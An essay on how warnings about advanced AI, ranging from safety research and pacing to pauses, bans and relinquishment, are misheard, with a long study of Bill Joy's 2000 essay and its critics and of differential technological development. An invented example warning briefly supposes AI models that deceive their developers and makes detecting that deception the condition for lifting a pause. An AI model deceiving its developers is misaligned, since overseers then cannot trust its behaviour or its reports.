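# Why warnings about advanced AI are heard as calls to give it up

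## What can a warning about AI ask people to do?

Since about 2000, scientists, engineers and heads of technology companies have warned in public that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction. Most of these warnings come with a request. Some authors want more research into making AI safe, some want a slower pace or a temporary stop, and a few want a permanent ban. They often complain that audiences hear only the ban. Judging that complaint requires knowing what each author requested, but even people on the same side use the usual words ("pause", "slow down", "stop") differently.

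### The technology in question

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Newer models overtake them within a year, so a rule about "frontier AI" covers different systems each year unless its drafters add a fixed measure.

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent" machine, which by his definition could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

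That loop is now called recursive self-improvement. AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. As Wen (2026) points out in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, each gain has to strengthen the system's capacity to produce the next one, so repeated optimisation alone does not qualify. Companies also define the term differently. *When AI builds itself*, an essay from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Other companies, according to Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), count any case where AI feeds back into improving a model. Recursive self-improvement in this wide sense has gone on for years, since programmers already use one generation of models to write code for the next, but Anthropic's models had not met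 the narrow definition by September 2026. So a call to "ban recursive self-improvement" could mean outlawing an everyday practice or something nobody has yet done.

### Requests in order of strength

The mildest request is for more safety research alongside development. Developers would put more money, people and computing power into understanding and controlling their systems, but otherwise carry on as before.

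Redirecting means asking people to change which technologies they build, or in what order, without slowing overall progress. The best-known version is differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and delaying dangerous ones so that the protection arrives first. For example, someone might ask laboratories to finish tools for repairing software before they release models that can break into it.

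A slowdown, or pacing, is continued development at a lower rate, so that safety work can keep up. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a forecasting group, defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) gives one argument for going slower, using an economic model in which people learn about a technology both by developing it and by waiting. Development is irreversible in the model, so restraint now has value because it keeps open the option of stopping later if the news is bad. Someone who supports a slowdown may therefore be considering a possible stop without asking for one.

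A pause, or moratorium, is a temporary stop to specified work, meant to last until a set date or until a condition is met. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for AI developers, describes the conditional kind in detail. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and no one pauses unless a model fails. That model's developer then pauses certain research and development, and other developers pause related work once they are notified. They analyse the dangerous capability, put precautions in place, and resume only when set conditions are met.

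A ban, or prohibition, forbids building something, either indefinitely or until a demanding condition is met. It can still be limited in scope. The moratorium in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) would last long enough to count as a ban, but researchers could still apply narrow AI to problems in biology and medicine, and more activities would be permitted as understanding improved.

The most extreme request is relinquishment, which means giving up a technology, or the pursuit of the knowledge behind it, because one judges it too dangerous. The computer scientist Bill Joy used the word in this sense in a 2000 essay. The inventor Ray Kurzweil responded by proposing fine-grained relinquishment, which means giving up only narrow, specified capabilities or practices while the field continues. Despite its name, this is in practice close to a ban on one kind of system. Critics who call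 someone a Luddite usually have general relinquishment in mind. The original Luddites were English machine-breakers of the 1810s, but the name is now a label for a person said to oppose technology as such.

These requests differ in degree, and sometimes changing a single number turns one into another. One of the AI Futures Project's proposals would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. Requiring only a small share for safety would be among the mildest requests. The proposed minimums, however, leave at most 5% for making models more capable, which would be a severe slowdown. If the customers' share were raised to 100%, the rule would essentially amount to a pause, as the group notes.

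People also disagree about what "pacing" means. The AI Futures Project lists a temporary pause as one way of pacing, whereas the AI safety researcher Daniel Eth treats pausing and pacing as opposites. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi relays Eth's comparison of pausing to stepping on the brakes, and of pacing to not bolting a rocket engine to a car that is already going 65 miles an hour. A reader who saw both uses could reasonably ask whether "pacing" includes stopping.

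### Five questions

Because these labels are so unreliable, it is safer to describe a request by its content. Five questions are enough to describe nearly any request: what it covers, when it starts, what ends it, who enforces it, and how the time should be used. Anthropic includes some of these when it writes that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

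Proposals often use a threshold of computing power to define which AI development they cover. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a regime in which states prohibit training runs above a specified amount of computation, monitor chips to check compliance, and restrict research that would make the threshold useless, such as better ways of spreading training over scattered machines. One advantage of a threshold is that inspectors can measure it. Newspapers would probably call such a cap a pause, but Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that it would not pause AI development even if it were below what companies commonly use, because better data and algorithms would continue to improve the models.

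Warnings about AI can ask people to stop now or to make sure they can stop later, and this is the difference in timing most easily missed. Anthropic argues in its essay that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development if the need arose, but it does not call on anyone to stop today. *The Closing Window* similarly argues that governments should keep the ability to impose restrictions if they come to believe the risks are unacceptable. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi also separates preparing the tools for a slowdown from using them, and notes that one can support moving resources into safety work while opposing a forced slowdown. Even people who want a real stop differ on when it should start. *Pause For Thought*, a survey of a 2023 debate, distinguishes a "simple" pause of about six months from a "surgical" one, which would start just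 before AI becomes dangerous and last about as long as the leading developers' lead over their rivals allows.

A pause or ban ends when its release condition is met, which may be a date, a test or a decision. Finke compares several such conditions. A fixed date is easy to verify but is a poor indicator of whether the danger has passed. A condition based on progress in safety and preparedness tracks the danger much better, but it is harder to verify, and signatories may disagree about whether it has been met. Finke reviewed eight arms-control and environmental regimes and found none with criteria for ending the whole agreement because it had achieved its purpose. They mostly set out how a single state may leave. Finke therefore recommends an agreement that runs for five years while a new organisation drafts the release conditions. If the parties could not then agree on them, they could extend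 the agreement by two years or let it end.

The release condition also determines whether a stop is a pause or a ban, and readers can honestly disagree about which it is. PauseAI, a campaign group, wants to halt only the largest general models and would let development resume once building provably safe AI becomes possible. By the group's own terms, this is a pause. But Finke notes that many people in AI development consider provably safe AI intractable, and to anyone who believes that, the proposal is a permanent ban.

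Enforcement is the detail authors are most likely to leave out, and governments leave it out too. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points to a US executive order from the same year that recognises the risks of frontier AI but does not settle who may order a company to halt a deployment. This gap matters more for an international stop because, as Anthropic argues, each developer would need to verify that the others had stopped.

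The purpose of a pause affects whether asking for one makes sense. In the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the danger that a month of pause removes depends on how fast safety knowledge grows, and that depends on the share of effort that goes to safety, so twelve months of intensive safety research is a different policy from twelve months of waiting.

A one-sentence warning can specify very little or a lot about what people should do, as two invented examples show. The first reads, "Advanced AI is becoming too dangerous, and the world must stop." The second reads, "From next January, national regulators should forbid training runs larger than today's largest until an independent panel confirms that developers can detect deception in their models, and developers should use that time to build tests for deception."

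| Question | First warning | Second warning |
|---|---|---|
| What is covered? | "Advanced AI", with no line drawn | Training runs larger than today's largest |
| When does it start? | (empty) | Next January |
| What ends it? | (empty) | The panel's confirmation that developers can detect deception |
| Who enforces it? | (empty) | National regulators |
| What is the time for? | (empty) | Building the tests |

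Someone reporting the first warning will fill in what it leaves out, probably without noticing. Because it doesn't say when the restriction would end or which AI it covers, the report can easily say "for ever" and "all AI". The wording allows both readings, though the author may have meant neither. The second warning leaves much less to fill in. It exempts existing models and any medical system that doesn't need a gigantic training run, and it has an end, though a sceptic may wonder how soon the panel would agree.

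### Mishearing and its neighbours

A listener mishears a warning when they report a demand that is broader, longer or more absolute than the one in the text. A broader demand covers more, such as "AI" instead of the largest training runs. A longer one leaves out when the restriction would end. A more absolute one omits conditions or exceptions, or turns a wish to be able to stop into a call to stop at once. Readers can check for these changes by comparing the listener's version with the original, if the original is specific enough. Where it isn't, as with nearly everything in the first invented warning, the listener has added something, but the author shares the blame.

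There is some testimony that people mishear these warnings. David Manheim, who took part in the 2023 debate and favoured a moratorium, wrote afterwards that the misleading terms had been his biggest surprise, and that many opponents were against something other than what supporters meant to propose. *Pause For Thought* quotes him at length. Because he had taken a side and didn't count how often this happened, his account is little more than a reason to look at particular cases.

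Three other reactions can be mistaken for mishearing, and one of them is disagreement. A critic who responds to the second invented warning by saying "they want to end AI" has misheard it, but one who says that foreign laboratories will overtake us while we wait has understood the request and rejects it. Nora Belrose's case against a pause in the 2023 debate was largely this kind of disagreement. She argued that safety researchers need advanced models to experiment on, and that a pause would drive work to countries less concerned about safety. She may be wrong, but stating the request more clearly would not answer her argument.

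Another critic might predict that the panel will never give its approval and the pause will become permanent. Matthew Barnett argued this in the same debate, citing supposedly temporary moratoria that had lasted, including the one on above-ground nuclear tests. PauseAI, which supports a pause, also concedes that one might end with all AI development becoming taboo or illegal, and gives this as a reason for stating release conditions in advance. Assessing the prediction requires the record of earlier moratoria, because the text of the warning cannot show what governments will do with it later.

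A listener may also understand a warning fully but suspect that the company issuing it wants to hobble its rivals or advertise the power of its own product. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some observers wondered this about Anthropic's essay, which appeared just before the company's planned stock-market listing. Even if the suspicion is correct, the request may still be a good one.

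People mix these reactions in real arguments, and a short phrase can hide which one the speaker means. "A ban in all but name" might come from someone who never read the release condition, or from someone who read it carefully and thinks no one can meet it. Only the first has misunderstood, and readers can tell the two apart by checking whether the critic mentions the condition.

Some warnings do ask for a ban. Finke cites a 2023 proposal by the physicist Anthony Aguirre as an example of the view that humanity should never develop certain levels of AI capability, and concludes that an agreement based on that view would contain no release condition. A newspaper could accurately report such a proposal as a call for a permanent ban, but the same headline would be wrong for the second invented warning, even if both authors feared the same catastrophe.

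## What did Bill Joy ask for in 2000, and what did his readers answer?

Readers who took Bill Joy's essay as a call to give something up were right. But he left it unclear how much they should give up, so some critics answered a broader request than others did. Joy was cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and had helped create the Java programming language, when the magazine Wired published his essay in April 2000. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms) might cause human extinction. He discussed AI mainly as the mind of future robots.

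### How Joy arrived at relinquishment

Joy dated his worry to autumn 1998, when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar and heard him say that technology would improve faster and faster and that people would become robots or merge with them. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Joy was most troubled by a passage quoted in it, "The New Luddite Challenge". "The New Luddite Challenge" supposes that machines can do everything better than people, and considers two outcomes. People may let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until nobody can run society without them and switching them off would amount to suicide. Or a small elite may keep control of the machines and no longer need the rest of humanity, which it could exterminate or keep in comfort like domestic animals.

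Readers of Kurzweil's book learn only when they turn the page that the passage is by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski criminally insane and a Luddite, but said that the label was not enough to dismiss the argument. That reasoning is fair, but introducing a proposal to give up technologies this way hurt his case, because it put Joy's name beside that of the best-known violent enemy of technology. Later in the essay, Joy felt he had to say that he was not a Luddite himself.

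Unlike Kaczynski's scenario, most of Joy's own argument depends on self-replication. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered microbe, a molecular machine or a robot might make more of its kind. In genetics, Joy feared a plague designed to kill selectively. In nanotechnology, he feared "gray goo", tiny replicators that escape, perhaps after a laboratory accident, and outcompete living things until they have destroyed the biosphere. In robotics, he expected that by 2030 manufacturers could build computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which might be enough for an intelligent robot. He thought it a small step from there to robots that make improved copies of themselves.

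Joy compared the new technologies with nuclear weapons partly to show why the old controls would fail. Building an atomic bomb took rare materials, guarded information and large facilities, so for a time only states could do it. Companies were developing the new technologies for profit, and a small group or even one person might misuse them with knowledge alone. Joy called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

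Joy also drew on the history of the atomic bomb. The physicists of the Manhattan Project began work because they feared Hitler would get the bomb, but they carried on after Germany's defeat. Joy thought this was probably because of the momentum that had built up before the first test. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic work under an international agency, but the plan failed, and the arms race followed. Joy concluded that people have to stop before a race begins, since it is very hard to end one.

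Joy then considered the alternatives. He thought colonising space would leave most people behind and might carry the danger along. The nanotechnologist Eric Drexler had proposed a shield of nanomachines that would act as an immune system for the biosphere, but Joy objected that nothing could prevent it from attacking the biosphere itself. He thought defences against engineered organisms and robots would be similarly dangerous, and would come too late anyway. That left "relinquishment: to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous", which people would do "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

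Joy's argument is weakest where he eliminates the alternatives. He rejected escape and shields, then called relinquishment the only realistic alternative, but he gave almost no space to safer designs, ordinary regulation, a slower pace or a temporary stop. Several of his critics focused on that omission.

### What he limited and what he left open

In this sentence, Joy proposes only to *limit* the development of technologies that are *too* dangerous and the pursuit of *certain* knowledge. Other passages also support a narrow reading. He thought golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its makers took care. His main concern about genetic engineering was the power to create a plague. When he discussed inspection, he wrote of distinguishing relinquished activities from legitimate ones, which would make no sense if whole fields were to close.

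Joy never said which technologies were too dangerous, though. The only list in the essay is of the three fields, so a reader who needs to know what he wants to stop will naturally use it. He also conceded that the three fields "do not divide clearly into commercial and military uses". If inspectors cannot separate the dangerous part of a field from the useful part, a rule against the dangerous part may have to cover both. He even wrote that humanity would have to agree on where it was heading before it could understand what to relinquish, so he was asking people to agree on a principle whose scope others would settle later.

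The gap is widest for AI. The closest Joy came to naming something to forbid was robots that make evolved copies of themselves, and he did not say whether research should stop well short of them. He worried that his own work might supply tools for building a successor to humanity, but he continued it, saying he would be morally obliged to stop if he came to believe that more reliable software made the world more dangerous.

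| Question | What Joy specified | What he left open |
|---|---|---|
| What does it cover? | Technologies that are "too dangerous" and some of the knowledge behind them | Which ones |
| When does it start? | Soon, before a race begins | Any date or trigger |
| What ends it? | (empty) | Whether anything would |
| Who enforces it? | Inspectors, a scientists' code of conduct, whistleblowers | Which body would inspect, and what it could do to violators |
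| What is the time for? | (empty) | What researchers in the three fields should do instead |

Joy named no condition under which the work could resume, so he was asking for full relinquishment rather than a pause. Yet he wanted a mild next step. His "immediate hope" was to take part in a larger discussion, and he had proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take up the subject. Someone who quoted only the end of the essay could truthfully say that he had asked for a conversation.

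Joy's model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries, which led to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. This precedent supports the narrow reading, because governments gave up a kind of weapon and kept microbiology. It is less encouraging about enforcement, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran a large weapons programme for years. Joy wanted an inspection regime like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale. The convention had no inspection regime in 2000, and negotiations to add one collapsed the following year.

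### What reporters and critics heard

Readers summarized the relinquishment sentence very differently. In a news report of 13 March, Markoff (2000) heard "a plea for reason and restraint" and quoted the sentence in full. When he asked Joy whether a technological species could expect to survive, Joy answered yes, "but not without additional care". Virginia Postrel, in Reason's *Joy, to the World*, quoted the sentence too, but summarized Joy's message as "Technological research must be stopped." Her summary left out the words "certain" and "too dangerous", which broadened Joy's request from a limit on some knowledge to an end to research in general.

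Most of Postrel's column, however, does not depend on that summary. She objected to what Joy did write, arguing that inspectors would have to watch every garage and basement on a planet of six billion people, and that poor countries would pursue nanotechnology for its promise of plenty whatever anyone in Aspen decided. She also called the essay an assault on commerce and a call for a static world. For this she could cite his remarks against "perpetual economic growth", though they are a small part of the essay. In The American Spectator in 2001, George Gilder and Richard Vigilante similarly treated the essay as a rationale for statism, possibly an unwitting one. The government control they opposed went beyond what Joy proposed, but his inspection regime gave them a reason to fear it.

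*Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a mailing-list post, describes about ten pages of letters from 85 readers in the magazine's July issue. Most were favourable, which disappointed the post's writer, who had expected them to criticise Joy harshly. The letters are poor evidence of support for relinquishment, because many only applauded Joy for raising the subject and the magazine chose which ones to print. But they do suggest that plenty of readers could take the essay as a warning without focusing on its remedy.

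**Kurzweil** wrote the reply that fits Joy's text best, although he somewhat overstated Joy's request. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) agreed that the dangers were real and said he often defended Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible. He asked at what level people should relinquish technology. Kaczynski would have them renounce all of it. Kurzweil took Joy to want them to give up whole fields such as nanotechnology. He considered this less sweeping but still untenable, because nanotechnology is where miniaturisation leads and many unconnected projects pursue it for different ends. He proposed fine-grained relinquishment instead, and called his difference with Joy one of "granularity".

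One of his examples was a ban on self-replicating machines that carry their own instructions for replication. In the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle's "Broadcast Architecture", machines would instead have to get those instructions from a secure central server, which could guard against unwanted copying. Factories could still use self-replicating machines, but a machine that escaped could not replicate on its own.

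Joy and Kurzweil disagreed about more than granularity, because Kurzweil also relied on defensive technology, which Joy had ruled out. Kurzweil's test case was the computer virus. People had once feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but the defences had mostly worked, and he put the damage at less than 0.1% of the networks' benefit. He answered the objection that computer viruses don't kill anyone by saying that lethal replicators would provoke a much more intense defence. That reply seems too quick, because an intense defence helps only if it arrives in time, and Joy had argued that a breakthrough could come suddenly and that its first failure might be irreversible. In his letter to Wired, Kurzweil wrote that fine-grained relinquishment would not solve the problem by itself but would give people more time to develop defences. In 2002, Nick Bostrom built a separate proposal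 around a similar idea, that defences should be developed before dangerous technologies.

The philosopher **Max More** answered the widest demand. In Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he took Joy to want everyone in the world to abandon all three fields "and all associated fields", though More added the associated fields himself. He thought this unworkable, because six billion people would never agree to it, and unethical, because billions would go on suffering from diseases that the technologies might cure. He accepted voluntary fine-grained relinquishment where a safer design exists, and pointed out that Drexler had long recommended nanomachines that stop working without some rare ingredient. But he argued that careless or hostile developers would refuse even that, so open societies should speed up and have their defences ready. Joy could have met only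 part of this objection by publishing a list of exactly what he wanted to stop, since More also wrote that mere survival was not enough, and that relinquishment might be the wrong choice even if it improved humanity's chances.

**Michael Dertouzos**, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, doubted that anyone could judge which technologies are too dangerous, as Joy's proposal required. His column *Not By Reason Alone* (MIT Technology Review, 2000) lists inventions with unforeseen results. Engineers built the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, so that researchers could share expensive computers, and radar was a weapon of war before it guided airliners. Dertouzos wrote that people cannot agree even in hindsight whether cars have been good for society, so they cannot decide in advance which technologies to give up. This objection does answer Joy, but Dertouzos went on to ask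 whether people should stop AI research, and then all research, neither of which Joy had proposed.

Dertouzos's argument also proves less than he wanted. If nobody can foresee consequences, nobody can foresee that they will be acceptable. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, the exchange of letters that followed, both men rejected Joy's remedy but disagreed about why. Kurzweil observed that we can see the danger in every college laboratory being able to make a self-replicating pathogen without anticipating every use of biotechnology. Dertouzos wanted people to stay "ready to stop, when danger is imminent", and until then to wait and see whether the dangers were more than imaginary. Joy would have replied that, with self-replication, it may already be too late by the time anyone sees the danger. Joy and Dertouzos disagreed about when to stop, although Dertouzos's column reads as a refusal ever to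 stop.

**John Seely Brown**, chief scientist at Xerox, and **Paul Duguid** addressed Joy's claim that technology was racing ahead with "no brakes" in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They accused him of tunnel vision for looking at technology and leaving out the society around it. They noted that enthusiasts in the 1950s had predicted a nuclear power plant in every home, but protesters, regulators, treaties and worried neighbours had slowed the industry to a crawl. Genetically modified food had also looked unstoppable until consumers and campaigners turned against it. They called Joy "no luddite" and were grateful for his warning, which they thought might help prevent what he feared.

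A year later, Brown and Duguid (2001) expanded on this in *Don't Count Society Out*, arguing that anything that replicates depends on its surroundings, so people can often control it by controlling the surroundings, as they did with public sanitation. They also warned against overestimating a threat. Thomas Malthus had calculated that the population would be 256 times larger by 2000, but it grew about sixfold. His error helped justify the harsh Poor Laws of the nineteenth century.

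These two critics understated Joy's request. They described his remedy as principled individuals refusing to do dangerous work, and left out the inspection regime that alarmed Postrel. Their best evidence also partly counts against them, because some of the restraints they admired worked only after campaigners had demanded that companies stop. Part of their reassurance is now out of date. They expected robots to remain harmless for a long time because machines could not learn in any significant way or hold a real conversation, and AI systems now do both.

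### Which objections reach a narrow version

Kurzweil, More and Postrel objected mainly to abandoning whole fields. Only some of these objections lose most of their force against a narrow rule.

The objection about lost benefits weakens the most. Kurzweil asked whether anyone would tell cancer patients that researchers were cancelling all bioengineered treatments. A rule against machines that can replicate in the wild cancels no treatment, as long as designers have another way to do the same job. When the same technology is both useful and dangerous, some of the benefit is still lost. Kurzweil made this point by again quoting Kaczynski, who had argued that people cannot keep modern medicine and discard the technology it depends on. Kurzweil agreed that benefits and risks are entangled, which is a problem for his own proposal because fine-grained relinquishment works only where they can be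 separated.

The risk of driving work underground also applies mainly to broad bans. If governments outlawed nanotechnology, thousands of respectable researchers would have to stop, and terrorists might gain what Kurzweil called "a monopoly on deadly expertise". Under a narrow ban, those researchers could keep working and build defences. The few people who want the forbidden device for its destructive power would hide under either ban.

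The infeasibility objection still holds because of those same people. Joy had argued that a small group with the right knowledge could cause a catastrophe. If so, a narrow rule can fail even when nearly everyone obeys it. More accepted that careful design could reduce accidents among developers willing to adopt it, but denied that it would restrain the others. A narrow rule is therefore a reasonable way to keep gray goo from escaping a well-run laboratory, but a poor defense against someone like Kaczynski with a degree in molecular biology, which was the case that frightened Joy most.

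The hardest objection to answer is that enforcing relinquishment could require tyranny. To confirm that nobody is building one kind of replicator, inspectors may need to look inside every laboratory that could build it, so a narrower rule does not always mean fewer searches. Kurzweil's alternative did not avoid this problem either, because he wanted computer-assisted surveillance by law enforcement alongside his guidelines and defences. The novelist Vernor Vinge, in a letter quoted in *Responses to Joy in Wired*, liked the idea of granularity but thought relinquishment was probably bad wherever enforcing it required technology that the enforcers had not relinquished.

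### Where Joy and Kurzweil met

Two later cases show fine-grained relinquishment in practice. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded to prepare society for nanotechnology, drew up guidelines for researchers. Kurzweil still described them as a proposal in October 2000, but by the following year Brown and Duguid reported that the institute had created a set, following the example of American health officials' rules for recombinant DNA research. The central commitment, according to Kurzweil, was that nanotechnologists would not develop physical entities that could replicate themselves in a natural environment.

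Such a commitment specifies exactly what it restricts and relies on professional ethics for enforcement. Kurzweil describes nothing that would end it, so it is as permanent as anything Joy proposed. Yet More, who thought relinquishment appalling, did not object to voluntary rules of this type. These critics cared much more about how broad a restriction was than how long it lasted. The guidelines were not a concession to Joy, though, since Drexler had been recommending safe designs for years before Joy's essay.

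Joy and Kurzweil agreed on the other case. In 2005 American scientists reconstructed the influenza virus that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and the government put its full genome in a public database. In a joint New York Times article that October, Joy and Kurzweil protested that the genome was in effect the design of a weapon of mass destruction. They called for international agreements among scientific organisations to limit such publications, and for a large programme to develop defences against new viruses. They did not ask anyone to give up virology, or even to stop studying this virus.

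Each had moved towards the other's position. Kurzweil now wanted to restrict a piece of knowledge, and Joy was asking for the sort of defensive technology he had dismissed as unachievable in time. Even this small request met the old objections. Defenders of publication again argued from lost benefits, saying that other laboratories needed the sequence to recognise dangerous strains and prepare vaccines. Joy had written in 2000 that ideas cannot be taken back once they are out, and by the time the article appeared, anyone could already download the sequence.

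### Did the word affect later warnings?

*Responses to Joy in Wired* predicted that "relinquishment" would be the buzzword of the new century and that every interest group wanting to coerce others would adopt it. There are small signs that the word caught on at the time. *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, the Foresight Institute's short notice of Dertouzos's column, appeared under the joking label "relinquishment-regarded-as-harmful". But people who later asked for restrictions on AI mostly spoke of pauses, moratoriums and pacing. Wired's own later description of the essay was vaguer. In the introduction to a 2003 interview with Joy, *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, Reiss called the essay "a Cassandra cry" and a striking display of ambivalence, terms that would not normally describe a demand to shut down three fields.

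Joy may still have taught a generation of technologists to expect that a warning about AI ends in a demand to give it up, but it is hard to tell, because they had other reasons to expect this. Critics of new technology were called Luddites before he wrote, and Joy mentioned a New York Times headline from November 1999 promising vitamin-enriched rice "unless the Luddites win". Brown and Duguid thought that people who doubt a new technology are usually cast as Luddites, and took their examples from the nuclear debate. The objections about black markets, lost cures and intrusive inspectors could occur to anyone considering a restriction, so their return in later debates is no evidence of Joy's influence. Better evidence would be critics who cite Joy, or use his word "relinquishment", when answering someone who has asked only for a slower pace or a temporary stop.

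## Why were proposals to redirect AI also called Luddite?

Two years after Joy's essay, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Existential Risks* (2002), in which he thanked Joy for discussions and shared his fear of self-replicating machines. But Bostrom thought that attempts to stop a technology usually fail, and that people should instead try to change the order in which technologies arrive. For most of the next twenty years, many people who worried about AI took a similar approach. They asked for safety research, or for safety to come first, and seldom asked anyone to slow down, but a Washington think tank still gave them a Luddite Award.

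### Changing the order of arrival

Bostrom's main argument against bans was that some people would evade them. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent a technology that is feasible and could make a lot of money, because the world has many independent governments and limited means of monitoring what people build. An imperfect ban is good enough for some technologies. The ozone layer, for example, can survive a few factories that keep making banned chemicals. But a single release of self-replicating nanobots ("gray goo") could be fatal, so a ban on them would have to hold everywhere.

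He also had reason not to want general relinquishment even if it worked. A permanent halt to technology would permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential, and he counted anything that did so as an existential catastrophe.

He argued that people can influence how fast particular technologies develop, and perhaps which comes first. This was his case for differential technological development, a term he introduced in the paper. In biology, for instance, governments would promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and delay biological weapons as much as they could.

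Suppose a dangerous replicator is due in year 10 and the defence against it in year 12. For two years, anyone who has the replicator could use it against people with no protection. Bostrom called such an interval a "period of vulnerability".

| Change | Hazard arrives | Defence arrives | Unprotected period |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 10 | Year 12 | 2 years |
| Defence two years sooner | Year 10 | Year 10 | None |
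| Defence three years sooner | Year 10 | Year 9 | None, with a year to spare |
| Hazard two years later | Year 12 | Year 12 | None |
| Hazard three years later | Year 13 | Year 12 | None, with a year to spare |
| Both three years later | Year 13 | Year 15 | 2 years |
| Both at half speed | Year 20 | Year 24 | 4 years |

Delaying both the dangerous capability and the defence against it by three years only postpones the dangerous period, and running all research at half speed doubles its length. A general delay might help in other ways, such as leaving time to negotiate a treaty. Having the defence ready a year early is useful because nobody knows the dates in advance and a defence protects no one until people have deployed it.

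The same arithmetic can favour going faster. At double speed, the hazard arrives in year 5 and the defence in year 6, which halves the unprotected period. Bostrom, who gave redirecting its name, used this type of argument to conclude that getting superintelligence early was desirable, though later warnings were about that same technology. He wrote that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, and that a superintelligence could shorten the wait for a defence against nanobots.

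His strategy did include restraint, since half of it was delay. He went much further for the worst case, in which a laboratory built an assembler, a machine that could make almost any structure atom by atom. He wanted governments to limit its uses, under thorough monitoring, until a defence was ready. Countries that refused to join would face pressure and, as a last resort, force. A reader looking for a prohibition could find something close to one here, though it is temporary and covers only the uses of a single machine.

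### Which technologies protect?

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, tried to make the idea useful to research funders and regulators. They took clean energy as their model, because governments and companies there had reduced a danger by speeding up the development of a substitute for the technology that caused it. They proposed delaying or halting technologies that raise a risk and prioritising three kinds that lower it. Anders Sandberg, a co-author, gives examples of each in his chapter *Differential Technology Development*. A safety technology modifies the dangerous thing, like the locks engineers began adding to nuclear weapons in the 1960s to prevent unauthorised use. A defensive technology reduces the harm without modifying the dangerous thing, as seat belts do. A substitute, such as solar power, does the same job with less risk.

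The main objection is that people can't reliably sort technologies this way, because so many have both uses. Sandberg himself gives examples of such misjudgments. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar because they saw no military value in it, and American engineers then used a translation in designing the stealth bomber. Sorting badly can waste money, and it can also lengthen the period without protection. If a funder in the example above backs a "protective" project that brings the defence forward by two years but the hazard by three, the defence arrives in year 10 and the hazard in year 7, so the unprotected period grows to three years.

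Sandberg replies that some technologies are easy to judge, such as solar power, which is roughly good, and a new long-lived poison, which is roughly bad. Prediction is also easier when the danger follows from what defines the technology, as with experiments that make a germ more transmissible, or when the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly. People who disagree about whether a technology is good overall may still agree on how to make it safer. Mistakes also matter less than they do with a ban, because one willing funder can start a protective project, while a single defector can undo a ban.

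These replies are good enough for vaccines and locks, and Sandbrink and his co-authors claim only that foreseeing effects and changing the timing are each "sometimes viable". AI is a harder case. Sandberg concedes that the method is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are unpredictable and mixed. He still thinks it is clear that methods of making AI safe should be advanced ahead of methods of making it more capable. But methods are hard to sort into those two groups, too. Training language models on human ratings made them better behaved, but it also made them much more useful, which attracted more money to the field.

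Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the idea a livelier name, "d/acc". The "acc" is short for acceleration, and Unchained quoted him as saying that the "d" stands for defensive, or perhaps decentralized or differential. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) wrote that technology is amazing and that delaying it does great harm, but that AI differs from other technologies and deserves unique care. He was replying to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, according to Fortune (2023).

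Buterin's main addition was decentralization. He complained that both AI's enthusiasts and its critics had too many plans that would give a few people "extreme and opaque power". Bostrom had listed surveillance among the technologies to pursue vigorously, because it makes regulations easier to enforce. Buterin instead preferred defences that don't require people to trust whoever runs them, which partly answers the old worry that restraint leads to tyranny. His *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) restated the idea, added "democratic" to the definition, and discussed a "soft pause", the ability to cut the world's computing power sharply for a year or two at a critical moment, in case milder measures failed. The researcher Michael Nielsen had already observed in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) that Buterin's stance was not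 solely "stop", "slow down" or "go faster".

Most d/acc proposals don't require anyone to stop anything. For example, one start-up investor offered twelve weeks of living expenses to founders of companies building defensive technologies, in a programme that 80,000 Hours advertised alongside its interview with Buterin. Sandberg thinks such proposals are easier to sell than slowdowns or bans, because researchers resist any threat to their funding and get excited about new money. But he says the approach will meet opposition wherever people think one side's gain is the other's loss.

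### The open letter and the Luddite Award

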